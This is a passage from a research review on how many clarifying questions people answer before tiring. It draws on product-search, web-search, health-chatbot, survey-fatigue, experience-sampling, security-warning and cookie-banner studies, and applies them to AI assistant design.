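People answered almost twice as many questions in the second condition but liked the system less. A high number of answers can therefore mean that a system is wasting people's time, so it is not a reliable sign of engagement.

The number of extra questions is about what the previous section would predict. At a 12.2% error rate, each answer carries at most 0.46 bits, so a system needs a little over twice as many answers as it would if they were all correct. The close match is partly luck, because most people in the second condition gave up before finding their product.

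The comparison also suggests that visible progress affects how tired people feel. About one person in seven gave tiredness as the reason for stopping when the pictures reliably got closer to the target, compared with one in three when wrong answers sent the search off course. The paper doesn't say whether people were assigned to the two conditions at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

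The number of questions people say they will answer seems to depend on how many they have just answered. In the first condition, where the median search took 7 questions, participants most often said they would answer 6 to 10. In the earlier study, where the median was 12, 71% said they would answer between 10 and 20. People may be reporting what they have just found bearable, which would make their answers a poor guide to how many questions they would tolerate from a different system.

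### Relevance

The product searches had few obviously bad questions, but Zou, Sun and colleagues deliberately included some in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. They gave 89 people web-search tasks, such as finding out about the city of Bellevue in Washington, and recorded 897 searches in 241 sessions. One group saw only ordinary results, while the other also saw clarifying questions above the results, with answers to click on. A good question was which Bellevue the person meant, with five listed, and a bad one was what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

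People clicked on an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the bad ones. Middling questions did as well as good ones, at 66%. The first question in a session got the most attention, so a bad start does a lot of harm. After a bad first question, only 12% of people engaged with the second if it was also bad, compared with 61% if it was good.

A good question after a bad one drew far more clicks than a second bad one, but satisfaction was only slightly higher. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.33 without any questions, 2.97 when one bad question followed another, 3.04 when a good question followed a bad one, and 3.65 when all the questions were good. Individual ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of around 1.2 in most groups, and the paper does not mark any of these differences as statistically significant, but efficiency shows a similar pattern. People who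 saw only good questions found relevant pages about 20% faster than those who saw none, while people who got a question with every search were roughly 20% slower.

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of web search, also found that good questions help and bad ones do harm. But it found that middling questions do harm too, and that showing no question may be better than showing a middling one. The two studies may have drawn the line between good and middling in different places. Both suggest that a system should not ask a question if it is unsure whether the question is good.

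By this standard, current AI agents ask many questions they should not. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, the agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. If people react to such questions as the web searchers did, the agents would lose much of their users' attention before asking a useful one.

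People can also welcome a question because it helps them work out what they want. Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, tested a system that asked questions before writing a one-page document. Users found questions that made them think more valuable than simple requests for information, although thinking takes more effort.

### Effort per answer

Describing a preference in words takes much longer than the few seconds needed to click "yes". *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 362 people from New York and New Jersey. Participants searched a catalogue of about 4,000 live events for one they would like to attend, and some won a real ticket. One group had menus for the date and type of event, plus a search box. Another could only chat with an AI system, and a third had both.

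The chat group spent 36.8% of their time writing requests and waiting for replies, compared with 2.6% for the menu group. Their searches took about 30% longer, and they were less satisfied with the event they chose (5.3 out of 7, against 5.9). They were also more likely to pick one of the first ten events they saw (62.8%, against 49.0%). People who had both tools did about as well as those with menus alone.

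Allu and Kagan call this "prompting fatigue". They argue that people ran out of patience while writing and waiting, then settled for something near the top of the list, which would be satisficing. Within the chat group, each extra minute of writing and waiting was indeed associated with a 10-point higher chance of choosing from the first ten. But they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish tired people from people who stopped looking because nothing further down was better. The order of the lists makes the second explanation more plausible, because the chat system put the closest matches first, while the menus listed events by date.

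The AI system in this experiment answered requests rather than asking a list of questions, so the result bears only indirectly on clarifying questions. But answering a question like "What sort of evening do you have in mind?" takes the same kind of writing. The menus are in effect a few optional questions that take only a click to answer, and they show which answers are possible. One chat user asked for food events, but there were none, as the menu would have shown.

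This suggests measuring how long people spend answering as well as how many questions they answer. Seven answers at five seconds each take 35 seconds, and two typed replies could easily take longer.

### Results between questions, and stakes

Google's research on health questions complicates the idea that a system should show results as early as possible so that people can see what their answers achieve. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 163 people asked AI systems about their own health.

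In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions. One answered immediately and then asked for more detail. The other had instructions to ask between 4 and 10 clarifying questions before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the second version, which one participant said was "more like the way it would work if you talk to a doctor". All ten answered questions from it, in conversations of 4 to 16 turns.

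In the second study, the system gave long answers straight away, with its questions at the end or in the middle. Only one person in ten answered any of them directly. The others had not noticed the questions or did not think they mattered. "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about," one said. These people did not realise they were meant to reply, so they had not reached a limit on how many questions they would answer.

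The researchers interviewed 12 more people about the layout, then put answers and questions in separate columns. In the final study, 130 people used both this version and an ordinary chatbot, in random order. They preferred the questioning version for helpfulness, relevance and fit with their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which system they would choose next time. Conversations averaged 4.51 turns with the questioning version and 3.69 with the ordinary one, partly because the study told people to spend at least three minutes on each. The two systems also had different layouts, so the questions may not be the only reason people preferred the questioning version.

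The extra length came entirely from people asking what was causing their symptoms. Their conversations lasted 4.96 turns instead of 3.29. For other health questions, such as how a diet works, the questioning version did not significantly change the length. Higher stakes could explain the difference, because a person with a worrying pain has good reason to keep answering. But a diagnosis also depends more on personal details, which people expect to be asked about. None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the questions the same, so the effect of stakes on people's tolerance for questions is still mostly a reasonable guess.

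### Satisfied people may check less

Even two questions can change how people behave afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. They were more satisfied than the other half and felt that the assistant understood them better. But they spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 in the group without questions, and accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%.

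Part of this increase may be reasonable, because the recommendations followed people's answers and so would have suited them better. Acceptance of correct recommendations rose by about as much (from 61% to 76%). But a better fit doesn't so easily explain a second result. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was on another topic. In the second case, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock herself and respect her answer, but then propose a delivery date a week after her deadline. Being asked about installation seems to have reassured people that the assistant had got the installation right.

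Two questions are unlikely to exhaust anyone, and these people were happy with the assistant. A developer who watched only for complaints and abandoned sessions would have missed the problem.

### What happens outside experiments

The companies that run AI assistants could use their own logs to measure how many questions people answer before they stop. They do not appear to have published, in 2025 or 2026, how often users skip or abandon clarifying questions. The Claude Code figures in the first section count how often it stopped to ask, not how often people replied.

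The largest set of field data is older and comes from the search engine Bing. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) covers 74.6 million occasions on which it showed a clarifying question. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" got far more clicks than generic ones such as "What would you like to know about [topic]?", and the gap between types of question was as large as 500%. But the paper gives only relative rates, so readers can't work out how many people ignored the questions.

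The Bing data also show that ignoring a question can be sensible. People clicked less than half as often when their search term had several distinct meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects. The researchers suggest that the top result often already covered the most common meaning, so people went straight to it. An assistant would therefore be wrong to treat every skipped question as a sign of fatigue.

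*ECLAIR* (2025), a more recent report on an assistant for businesses, describes plans to track users' reactions to clarifying questions. The developers first want at least 98% of the questions to be necessary and accurate, and then intend to turn the feature on for a sample of users. They have already noticed that some people type only keywords, as they would into a search engine, and that guessing what they mean often works better than asking. Without field data, researchers have to simulate inattentive users. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) simulates a user who dismisses each question with a fixed probability of 20%, however many came before. Real users may well become more dismissive as questions accumulate.

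### Ranges for different tasks

The evidence supports rough ranges for how many questions people have answered or accepted in particular situations. These ranges may be higher than the number of questions people would answer carefully.

| Situation | Questions people will usually answer | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, with results already on the page | One, if it is good; often none if it is bad | One controlled study with measured clicks, supported by relative rates from Bing |
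| Finding a particular product, with one-click answers and visible results | About 4 to 12; around 20 is possible, with many more complaints | Three small experiments with paid participants |
| Asking about one's own symptoms | At least 4 before any answer | Ten interviews, and a larger study in which conversations averaged about 5 turns |
| Answering one-click questions for pay | 200 or more in total, over many short tasks | An average from one experiment, which did not test for a limit |

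The 30 answers that the assistant would need from the traveller are well outside the comfortable range for a search, though ten would be within it. (Preference comparisons, such as choosing between two robot movements, may have a different limit, which a later section takes up.)

No single number could cover all these cases, because people seem to weigh each question against what they expect to get for answering it. The traveller might happily answer twelve questions about a honeymoon hotel if the list improved every time, but resent a second question about a taxi to the airport. A developer who used the 11 questions from the product-search experiment as the budget for every task would ask far too many about the taxi and perhaps too few about the hotel.

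Her patience may also depend on what other systems have asked of her that day. In all of these experiments, people dealt with one system at a time, so none measured how many questions a person will answer in a day from a travel assistant, a coding agent and a bank's chatbot together.

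## Do survey answers get worse as questions accumulate?

People may put less thought into their answers as questions accumulate. Survey researchers have the best evidence, because they can ask some people a question early and others the same question late, then compare the answers. Their questionnaires are also far longer than any list of questions an AI assistant is likely to ask, so if answers stay good throughout an hour-long survey, a dozen questions about a flight should do little harm.

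### Why people take shortcuts

Most of this research starts from the psychologist Jon Krosnick's 1991 account of satisficing. In that account, as Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023) explain in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, a careful answer takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgment and reporting it. Someone who satisfices hurries these steps or leaves some out. Suppose the assistant asks the traveller how much she minds arriving late in the evening, on a scale from 1 to 7. To answer carefully, she would think about when her conference starts and how well she sleeps in hotels. In a hurry, she might go by whatever she remembers of her last trip. She could also press 4 because it is in the middle, without thinking about travel.

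According to Krosnick, people are more likely to satisfice if the question is difficult, if they are less able to do the thinking it requires, or if they have little motivation. A long series of questions probably lowers motivation, but practice also makes the questions easier. By her third booking, for example, the traveller knows what a "flexible fare" is. Answers should therefore get worse only if people lose motivation faster than they gain practice. Kraemer and colleagues saw arguments for both outcomes, so they predicted that satisficing would change with repetition but did not predict the direction.

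Researchers look for satisficing in the pattern of answers. People may give every item in a list the same rating, choose the first option, agree with every statement, say "don't know", skip items, or answer faster than anyone could read. Each of these signs can have another explanation. Someone who says "don't know" may not know, and someone who answers fast may have seen the question before. Experiments that randomize where a question appears in the questionnaire are more informative, because if people report fewer purchases when the question comes late, the reason can't be that they bought less.

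### Evidence that answers get worse

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) ran a web survey in Croatia in which people gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to the later questions, according to *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025). Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that these respondents skipped more questions near the end. Of the people told that the survey would take 10 minutes, 75% started it, compared with 65% of those told 20 minutes and 62% of those told 30.

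Fast and uniform answers suggest less effort, but they don't show how much information was lost. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of the loss, using interviews from a study of cash transfers in rural Liberia and Malawi. The researchers interviewed about 5,600 people, most of them twice, for around two and a half hours each time. After about 80 minutes of questions in a fixed order, they asked the next three blocks of questions in an order chosen at random from the six possible.

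People reported less when a question came later. For open questions, such as how many times they had given money to others in the past month, each extra hour before the question reduced the number of items reported by 26% to 64% in the four categories with a clear effect. When the interviewer went through a fixed list, the number fell by 10% to 19% in the categories with a clear effect and did not detectably change for savings, loans or durable goods. Reported spending on food fell by 25%.

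These figures for an extra hour are extrapolations. The random order moved a typical section by half an hour at most, which would reduce reported food spending by about 13%. Because the opening was the same for everyone, the experiment also can't show whether answers had already got worse in the first hour. And the interviewers had been working for just as long as the people they interviewed, so some of the missing items may be the result of tired interviewers, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge. (An AI system that asks the questions would not have this problem.)

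Fatigue can also bias the results, because it affects the last questions most. In rural Ghana, Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2021) had one person describe the work of everyone in the household, and randomised the order in which the household members came up. They report in *Are we done yet?* that moving someone one place down the list reduced the number of activities reported for that person by 2.2%. Overall, about one activity in twelve went unreported. For women and young people it was closer to one in nine, partly because they tended to come later in the list and partly because a late position reduced their totals by more. Such data would therefore understate how much women and young people work, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

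Voters show a similar decline when a ballot is long. The same contest may be one voter's fifth decision and another's fifteenth, depending on how many local issues are on the ballot. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) used these differences as a natural experiment and found that voters who had already faced more decisions were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. They estimate that without this effect, abstentions would have been 8% lower and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

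Tired people may fall back on a default answer, so the direction of their errors depends on which default the designer has given them. A voter who hasn't studied a proposition can vote "no" and leave the law as it is, but the easy answer to an AI agent's approval request is usually "yes".

### Evidence that answers hold up

Other experiments found almost no decline. One closely resembles how AI developers collect preference comparisons. In 2015, political scientists paid 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk $1.25 each to choose between two imaginary candidates for US president, 30 times in a row. Each screen listed 4 to 20 facts about the candidates, such as their religion, income or favourite sport, and always included their education and party. The researchers calculated how much each fact affected people's choices.

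In the first comparison, education changed a candidate's chance of being chosen by 18.6 percentage points, and party changed it by 26.3. These effects fell to 15.2 and 23.8 points in the second comparison, then barely changed, and were 14.0 and 23.3 in the 30th. Almost nobody dropped out. A second sample of 1,613 people, from a commercial survey panel with less practised members, gave similar results.

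These figures give a rough estimate of how many people had stopped reading. Someone who picks at random ignores both education and party, so both effects would shrink by the share of people who did that. Between the second comparison and the 30th, the education effect shrank by 8% and the party effect by 2%. If random picking was the reason, then between 2% and 8% of the people who were choosing with some care at the second comparison had stopped doing so by the 30th. The changes are small enough that the true figure could be zero.

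The effects of other facts, such as age, military service and policy positions, also held up, so people probably did not start saving effort by looking only at party. This calculation would not have detected that shortcut, because the party effect would have stayed high while the answers became less informative.

At a 17% error rate, the travel assistant needed at least 30 answers to find the traveller's profile, and these workers made 30 comparisons with little sign of decline. But they were practised and paid, and presidential candidates are a familiar subject. The researchers warned that people might tire sooner of comparing complicated policies. The largest drop came right after the first comparison, so a system that can ask only a few questions should probably start with the most important one.

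Hanson and colleagues tested much longer questionnaires. They sent 4,000 Austrian households one of two versions of the European Social Survey, with an announced length of 35 or 50 minutes (people actually took about 10 minutes longer). The longer version had a lower response rate, 34% compared with 38%. Otherwise the versions differed little. Of 121 questions that appeared in both, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the longer version and 3.2 in the shorter one. Ratings of 21 personal values, in the final section, were equally varied in both groups. About 57% of each group agreed to further contact.

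This result shows that making a long survey longer did little additional harm, but answers could still have got worse after 20 minutes in both versions. The comparison also leaves out everyone who declined to take part. Participants had received €5 in advance and would get a voucher for €10 or €25 when they finished.

The Austrian results also suggest that what people say they will tolerate is a poor guide to what they do, as in the product searches. Hanson and colleagues cite a survey in which German panel members put the maximum acceptable length of an online survey at 20 to 28 minutes. Yet a third of the Austrians asked to spend 50 minutes did so, and their answers were no worse than those of people given a shorter questionnaire.

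### What could explain the difference

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can settle why some found a decline and others did not.

| Setting | Length | What people had to do | What a lazy answer saved | Did answers get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews in Liberia and Malawi | 2 to 3 hours | Remember purchases, payments and events | Thought and follow-up questions | Yes |
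| Phone interviews with some of the same people | 30 to 40 minutes | Remember purchases and payments | Thought and follow-up questions | Yes |
| Long ballots | Varies | Choose candidates and vote on propositions | Reading and thought | Yes |
| Imaginary candidates | 30 choices | Compare two profiles | Reading and thought | Slightly after the first choice, then hardly at all |
| European Social Survey in Austria | About 45 or 60 minutes | Mostly give opinions | Reading and thought | No difference between versions |

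Interview length cannot fully explain the decline. Jeong and colleagues also randomised the order of questions in phone interviews with 780 people. These interviews took only 30 to 40 minutes, but the decline was steeper than in the long interviews. Their estimates imply that moving the spending questions ten minutes later reduced the number of foods people reported by about 8%. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* also cites a phone survey in Ethiopia by Abay and colleagues, in which a 15-minute delay reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8% to 17%.

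Remembering is probably harder to sustain than choosing. A person asked how often she gave money away last month has to search her memory, and she can stop searching whenever she likes. Someone comparing two candidates has everything on the screen. An assistant may ask for a choice ("Which of these two flights would you rather take?") or for a memory ("What did you dislike about the hotels you stayed in this year?"). But voters also had a choice in front of them, and their decisions still got worse.

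Payment may have helped too. The Mechanical Turk workers and the Austrians were paid to take part, while voters were not. But none of these experiments compared paid and unpaid people on the same task, so the size of any effect is unknown.

People may also have reported less in the interviews to avoid follow-up questions. For each payment that people in Liberia and Malawi said they had received, the interviewer asked five more questions, such as who sent it and from where. Each food on the list led to only two more, about how much they had spent. Reports fell faster for the open questions than for the fixed lists, as one would expect if people were avoiding follow-ups. But the difference could also arise because lists help people remember, or because the two formats covered different topics.

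Jeong and colleagues doubt that avoidance is the only cause. By the time they randomised the phone interviews, respondents had already answered at least seven rounds and knew that a "no" would save time. If respondents had just been exploiting this, the researchers argue, they would have done so from the first question, and the order would not have mattered. But people may know about a shortcut and take it only once they are tired, which weakens the argument. The researchers conclude that mental effort and deliberate shortcuts probably both play a part.

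An experiment could separate the two by asking everyone the same questions and randomly varying whether a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Until someone does this for AI assistants, developers should assume that users will notice when honest answers lead to more questions. If "Do you have any dietary requirements?" leads to four more questions when a traveller says "yes" and to the booking page when she says "no", she may soon start saying "no" even when she has requirements.

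### Asking every day

Answering an assistant's questions in daily use is more like taking part in experience sampling than filling out one long survey. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people several times a day to report what they are doing and feeling. They can vary the number of prompts separately from the number of questions in each one.

In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues varied both how often they questioned 163 students in Belgium and how long the questionnaires were. For two weeks, each student's phone beeped three, six or nine times a day, each time with a questionnaire of up to 30 or up to 60 items. The daily maximum ranged from 90 items on the lightest schedule to 540 on the heaviest.

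Students given the 60-item questionnaire rated the burden 0.62 points higher on a seven-point scale than those given the shorter one, rated their own attention 0.24 points lower, and completed fewer questionnaires. A woman prompted three times a day would complete an estimated 84% of the long questionnaires, compared with 89% of the short ones. Extra prompts made no consistent difference. Completion fell over the two weeks in all groups, but reported burden and attention did not change.

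Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design on careless and insufficient*, reanalysed the same data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated how often students answered carelessly from the time students spent on each screen. Students who received more prompts a day answered carelessly more often, and their rate of careless answers rose faster from day to day, though not within a day. Questionnaire length made no difference.

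Both results could be right, because they concern different ways of saving effort. Ulitzsch and colleagues suggest that people may leave a long questionnaire unfinished but click quickly through a short one that keeps coming back. The experiment's rules may have encouraged quick clicking, because students could not skip individual items and knew they had to answer a minimum number of prompts to get their full payment. An agent that won't continue until it gets an answer puts its user in a similar position, since the only quick way to proceed is to click any answer.

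The reanalysis may also have mistaken practice for carelessness. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report that response times among 706 adults fell by 32% over a week, most steeply in the first nine prompts. They attribute such falls largely to familiarity with the questions. Students who received nine prompts a day got three times as much practice as those who received three. Ulitzsch and colleagues got the same result from several versions of their model, but their estimates of carelessness were not substantially related to students' own reports of attention or to the attention checks.

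Those checks were too few to settle the matter. On four days, one item told students to choose a particular answer, and they got it wrong in only 19 of 528 cases. Ten students made all the errors.

### Two more experiments, and a difference in pay

*The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) reports separate experiments on prompt frequency and questionnaire length with German students. In the first, 313 students received either three or nine prompts a day for a week. Students who received nine felt more burdened (2.56 compared with 2.01 on a seven-point scale), but they completed a similar share of their questionnaires (68% compared with 71%), and their answers varied about as much as those of the other group.

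Pay may explain why extra prompts felt like a burden in the German study but not in the Belgian one. In Belgium, Eisele and colleagues paid participants €40, €60 or €80 depending on the number of prompts, whereas in Germany, Hasselhorn and colleagues offered both groups the same amount. An assistant's users aren't paid more for answering more questions, so the German result is probably the better guide to how they would feel.

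In the second experiment, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 items three times a day for two weeks. Students given 82 items did not feel more burdened and completed the questionnaire about as often, but their reports of mood varied about 16% less from one prompt to the next. The link between how sociable they had been and how good they felt was also weaker.

It seems more likely that students were paying less attention by the time they reached the mood items, near the end, than that answering more questions had taught them to report their mood more precisely. More precise reporting would also remove some random variation, but the link between sociability and mood should then have stayed the same or become stronger. The long version took less than four minutes on average, so answers can apparently lose detail quickly, even when nobody complains.

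| Analysis | More prompts a day | More questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Eisele and colleagues | No consistent effect | More burden, fewer completed questionnaires, slightly less reported attention |
| Ulitzsch and colleagues, same data | More careless answers, increasing over days | No effect on careless answers |
| Hasselhorn and colleagues | More burden, no detectable effect on answers | Less varied mood reports, no detectable effect on burden or completion |

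### How many answers are careless?

Researchers disagree partly because they have no accepted way to measure carelessness. *Identifying careless responding in ecological momentary assessment* (2025) compared 13 methods for detecting it on 206,318 observations from 1,194 people, and the methods produced very different results.

In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, the share of questionnaires with suspect answers depended heavily on how researchers measured it. Ratings of anxiety and relaxation should move in opposite directions, but they were almost unrelated in questionnaires that students completed at a second or less per item. Only 0.13% of the 33,626 questionnaires were that fast. When the researchers looked instead for answers that hardly varied within a questionnaire, they flagged between 0.7% and 10.1% of questionnaires, depending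 on the threshold.

Trends over time may be more reliable than any single percentage if the measure stays the same. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* combined several studies and found that people kept responding at the same rate while their answers became more uniform. Stone and colleagues cite another study in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in a week. They stress that such changes can happen, without claiming that they happen in every study.

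Repetition can also change what an answer means. Stone and colleagues describe research in which people who repeatedly answered questions about anxiety came to set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious. People also tend to report stronger negative feelings at the start of a study than later on, for no apparent reason. If an assistant asks the traveller to rate its suggestions every day, her average rating could drift even if neither the suggestions nor her tastes change.

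Results are more reassuring when surveys are further apart. Kraemer and colleagues surveyed members of a German online panel six times, either monthly or about every three months. They found satisficing in every round, enough to shift some results by 15% or more, but it did not increase over the six rounds. However, between 36% and 47% of people had dropped out by the last round, and those who stayed may have minded the surveys least.

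### What this means for an assistant in daily use

A dozen requests a day is a small load compared with the 90 to 540 items the Belgian students faced. But the students were paid and answered for two weeks, while someone might use an assistant for years. On the other hand, the traveller has more reason to answer carefully, because she will have to take the flight. The experiments therefore can't establish a daily limit, but they give some guidance on how to ask.

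If the assistant has six questions for the traveller today, sending them together seems better than sending them one at a time, unless one answer determines what to ask next. The harm from long questionnaires appeared when researchers went from about 30 items to 60 or more, so six short questions in one message are unlikely to cause it. Six separate interruptions would probably annoy her more and, if Ulitzsch and colleagues are right, could also make her less careful as the days go by. The most important question should come first, as Jeong and colleagues recommend for surveys.

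The assistant should also let her decline a question, perhaps with a button marked "you decide". Declining would leave a gap in the records, but a gap does less damage than a careless answer that the system treats as a real preference.

Response rates and complaints will not reveal whether people are still reading, since answers can lose detail while both stay the same. Kraemer and colleagues measured satisficing by randomly giving people one of two versions of the same question, and a developer could do something similar by swapping the order of two options. Suppose that a share *s* of users always pick whichever option comes first, and that a share *p* of the rest prefer the direct flight. Then

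share choosing the direct flight when it comes first = s + (1 − s)p

share choosing the direct flight when it comes second = (1 − s)p

The share of users who pick the first option regardless of what it is, *s*, equals the percentage who choose an option when it comes first minus the percentage who choose it when it comes second. If 62% of users choose the direct flight when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, then *s* is 12%. Among the other 88%, 0.50/0.88, or about 57%, prefer the direct flight.

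Unlike questions with known answers, this check uses none of the query budget, because every question still gathers information the system needs. It works only with many answers, and it would miss people who always press the last button or choose at random. The order of the options may also sway attentive people when the options are nearly equal, which would make *s* too high. But a developer who repeated the check every week could see whether *s* was rising and cut the number of questions before the answers became much worse.

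## Why do people click through consent banners and security warnings?

People face much the same question each time they see a consent banner or security warning, whereas survey questions mostly differ from one another. One quick click also lets people return to what they were doing. An AI agent that needs permission for every purchase or file change puts its users in a similar situation, so research on banners and warnings can help show what those users' clicks mean.

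### Habituation and habit

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a 1970 theory of habituation to explain why people respond less to repeated security warnings. The first time a user sees a warning, she looks at it properly, and her brain stores a rough model of it. When another warning appears, her brain automatically compares it with that model, without her noticing. If the two match, the visual areas of her brain respond less, and her eyes stop at fewer points on the screen. A break helps because the model fades while she sees no warnings, so the next one matches it less well and she attends to it more. After a single day the recovery is only partial, because the model has not faded completely.

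Habituation can also spread to a new prompt that resembles a familiar one, which psychologists call generalisation. This is dangerous when a serious warning appears in the same window, with the same buttons, as hundreds of trivial ones. Vance and colleagues mention generalisation but did not test it, and the older studies they review are only suggestive. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of them said this was because they saw warnings every day. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw the same message repeatedly in a short time, and only 14% noticed immediately when its content changed.

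Unlike habituation, which makes people look at a warning less, a habit is a learned action that a cue sets off, such as clicking "accept" whenever a box covers the page. The habit lets people respond without looking. Rewards strengthen habits, and every click on "accept" has opened the page they wanted. A warning with a new look may therefore regain their attention for a moment and still get the usual click.

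### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues measured habituation directly in 15 people, who each spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days. Every day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. The images included 40 different security warnings, each shown four times, and participants rated how serious the warnings were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed each time, with a red background, an added symbol, a jiggle or a zoom.

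As people saw the same warnings repeatedly, activity in the visual areas of their brains fell and their eyes moved less. Their eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, the number of stops fell by about 0.25 with each repeat, or 0.76 over three repeats. A night without warnings restored 0.37, so people recovered roughly half of each day's lost attention by the next session.

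Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Each day's images also included 20 pictures of ordinary software that participants had never seen, and the researchers compared responses to these with responses to the repeated images. Participants who were only tired would have responded less to both.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in eye movements within a session by about a third. Eye movements did not recover more overnight for changing warnings than for static ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The sample was small, and participants saw 160 warnings in 15 minutes, far more than anyone sees outside a laboratory.

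### Three weeks of app warnings

In the second, more realistic experiment, students had to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones, using an online app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's requested permissions. The researchers told students to reject any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

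The analysis covers the 102 students who took part for at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. For 55 students, the warnings always looked the same, and the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% at the start to 55% after three weeks. For the other 47, the warnings changed appearance every time, and the share fell from 87% to 76%.

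The students still seemed to care about the dangers. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones.

Habituation is the most likely cause of 21 points of the 32-point fall among students whose warnings stayed the same. The fall was only 11 points among students whose warnings changed, and the two groups differed only in how the warnings looked. Those 11 points could be due to slower habituation to the changing warnings, or to fading interest in the study. Some students may also have decided that the warnings were false alarms (discussed in the next section), because no one in either group was harmed by installing a risky app.

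### Would variety keep working?

Changing the warnings mainly delayed the decline. In the study's statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7% if the warnings looked the same and about 1.2% if they changed. At the slower rate, students with changing warnings would also have fallen to a 55% rejection rate after about 140 warnings, which would have taken them six weeks instead of three.

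Even that may be optimistic, because the experiment ended before the designs had to start repeating. It had 16 designs, and each student saw them in sets of four, with a new set every four days. The designs would have lasted 16 days, and the experiment lasted 15, so it can't show what happens once people have seen them all. People may also learn what the designs have in common, such as the position of the buttons, and habituate to that.

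A change of appearance would probably stay effective longer if it conveyed information. If a red background appeared only when an app could spend money, people would have a reason to keep noticing it. In this experiment the designs changed at random, so students learned nothing from the color of a box. An AI system could easily reword every request, but the changes would also be random, and a user who has learned where the "approve" button is may not read the new words.

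### Cookie banners in ordinary browsing

Cookies are small files that websites store in a browser. They let a shop remember what is in a customer's basket and let advertisers track people from site to site. EU law requires consent for this tracking, which is why so many sites show a banner.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied 563 Americans who had installed a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners on the sites they visited. Where possible, the extension passed each choice on to the site, so the choices had real effects. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. For each new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random.

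The neutral banner's first screen had settings, accept and reject buttons in the same style. With it, people accepted all cookies on 65% of the assigned sites and 61% of the sites they visited on their own. (A 2024 draft of the study, *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, gave 62% and 55%.) The table shows how three other designs changed their choices during ordinary browsing.

| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
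|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Accept" moved to the top | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| No "reject" button on the first screen | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| No "accept" button on the first screen | 18% | 23% | 52% |

The order of the buttons made little difference, and greying out the alternatives to "accept" had no additional effect. Extra clicks had a much larger effect. Going through the settings menu took about four more seconds and prevented two-thirds of rejections. At the average American wage, four seconds are worth about four cents. Either most people who would reject a site's cookies value doing so at less than four cents per site, or they did not realise that "Cookie Settings" would let them reject cookies.

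Closing a banner is harder to interpret. In the final survey, 52% of participants believed that clicking the "X" rejected cookies, and 22% believed that it accepted them. Most American websites treat the click as acceptance, so many people accepted cookies when they thought they were rejecting them.

### Do more banners wear people out?

The experiment also tested whether frequent banners cause fatigue. The extension showed one group a banner at most once every ten minutes and another at most once an hour, so the first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. The two groups made almost the same choices. The estimate is imprecise enough that more frequent banners could still have raised or lowered the share of closed banners by about six percentage points.

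In their 2024 draft, Farronato and colleagues reported this result and concluded that more exposure does not cause choice fatigue. They also found that people closed more banners as the week went on. They keep both findings in an appendix to the 2025 version, but add that the difference between 30% and 53% may have been too small to produce an effect.

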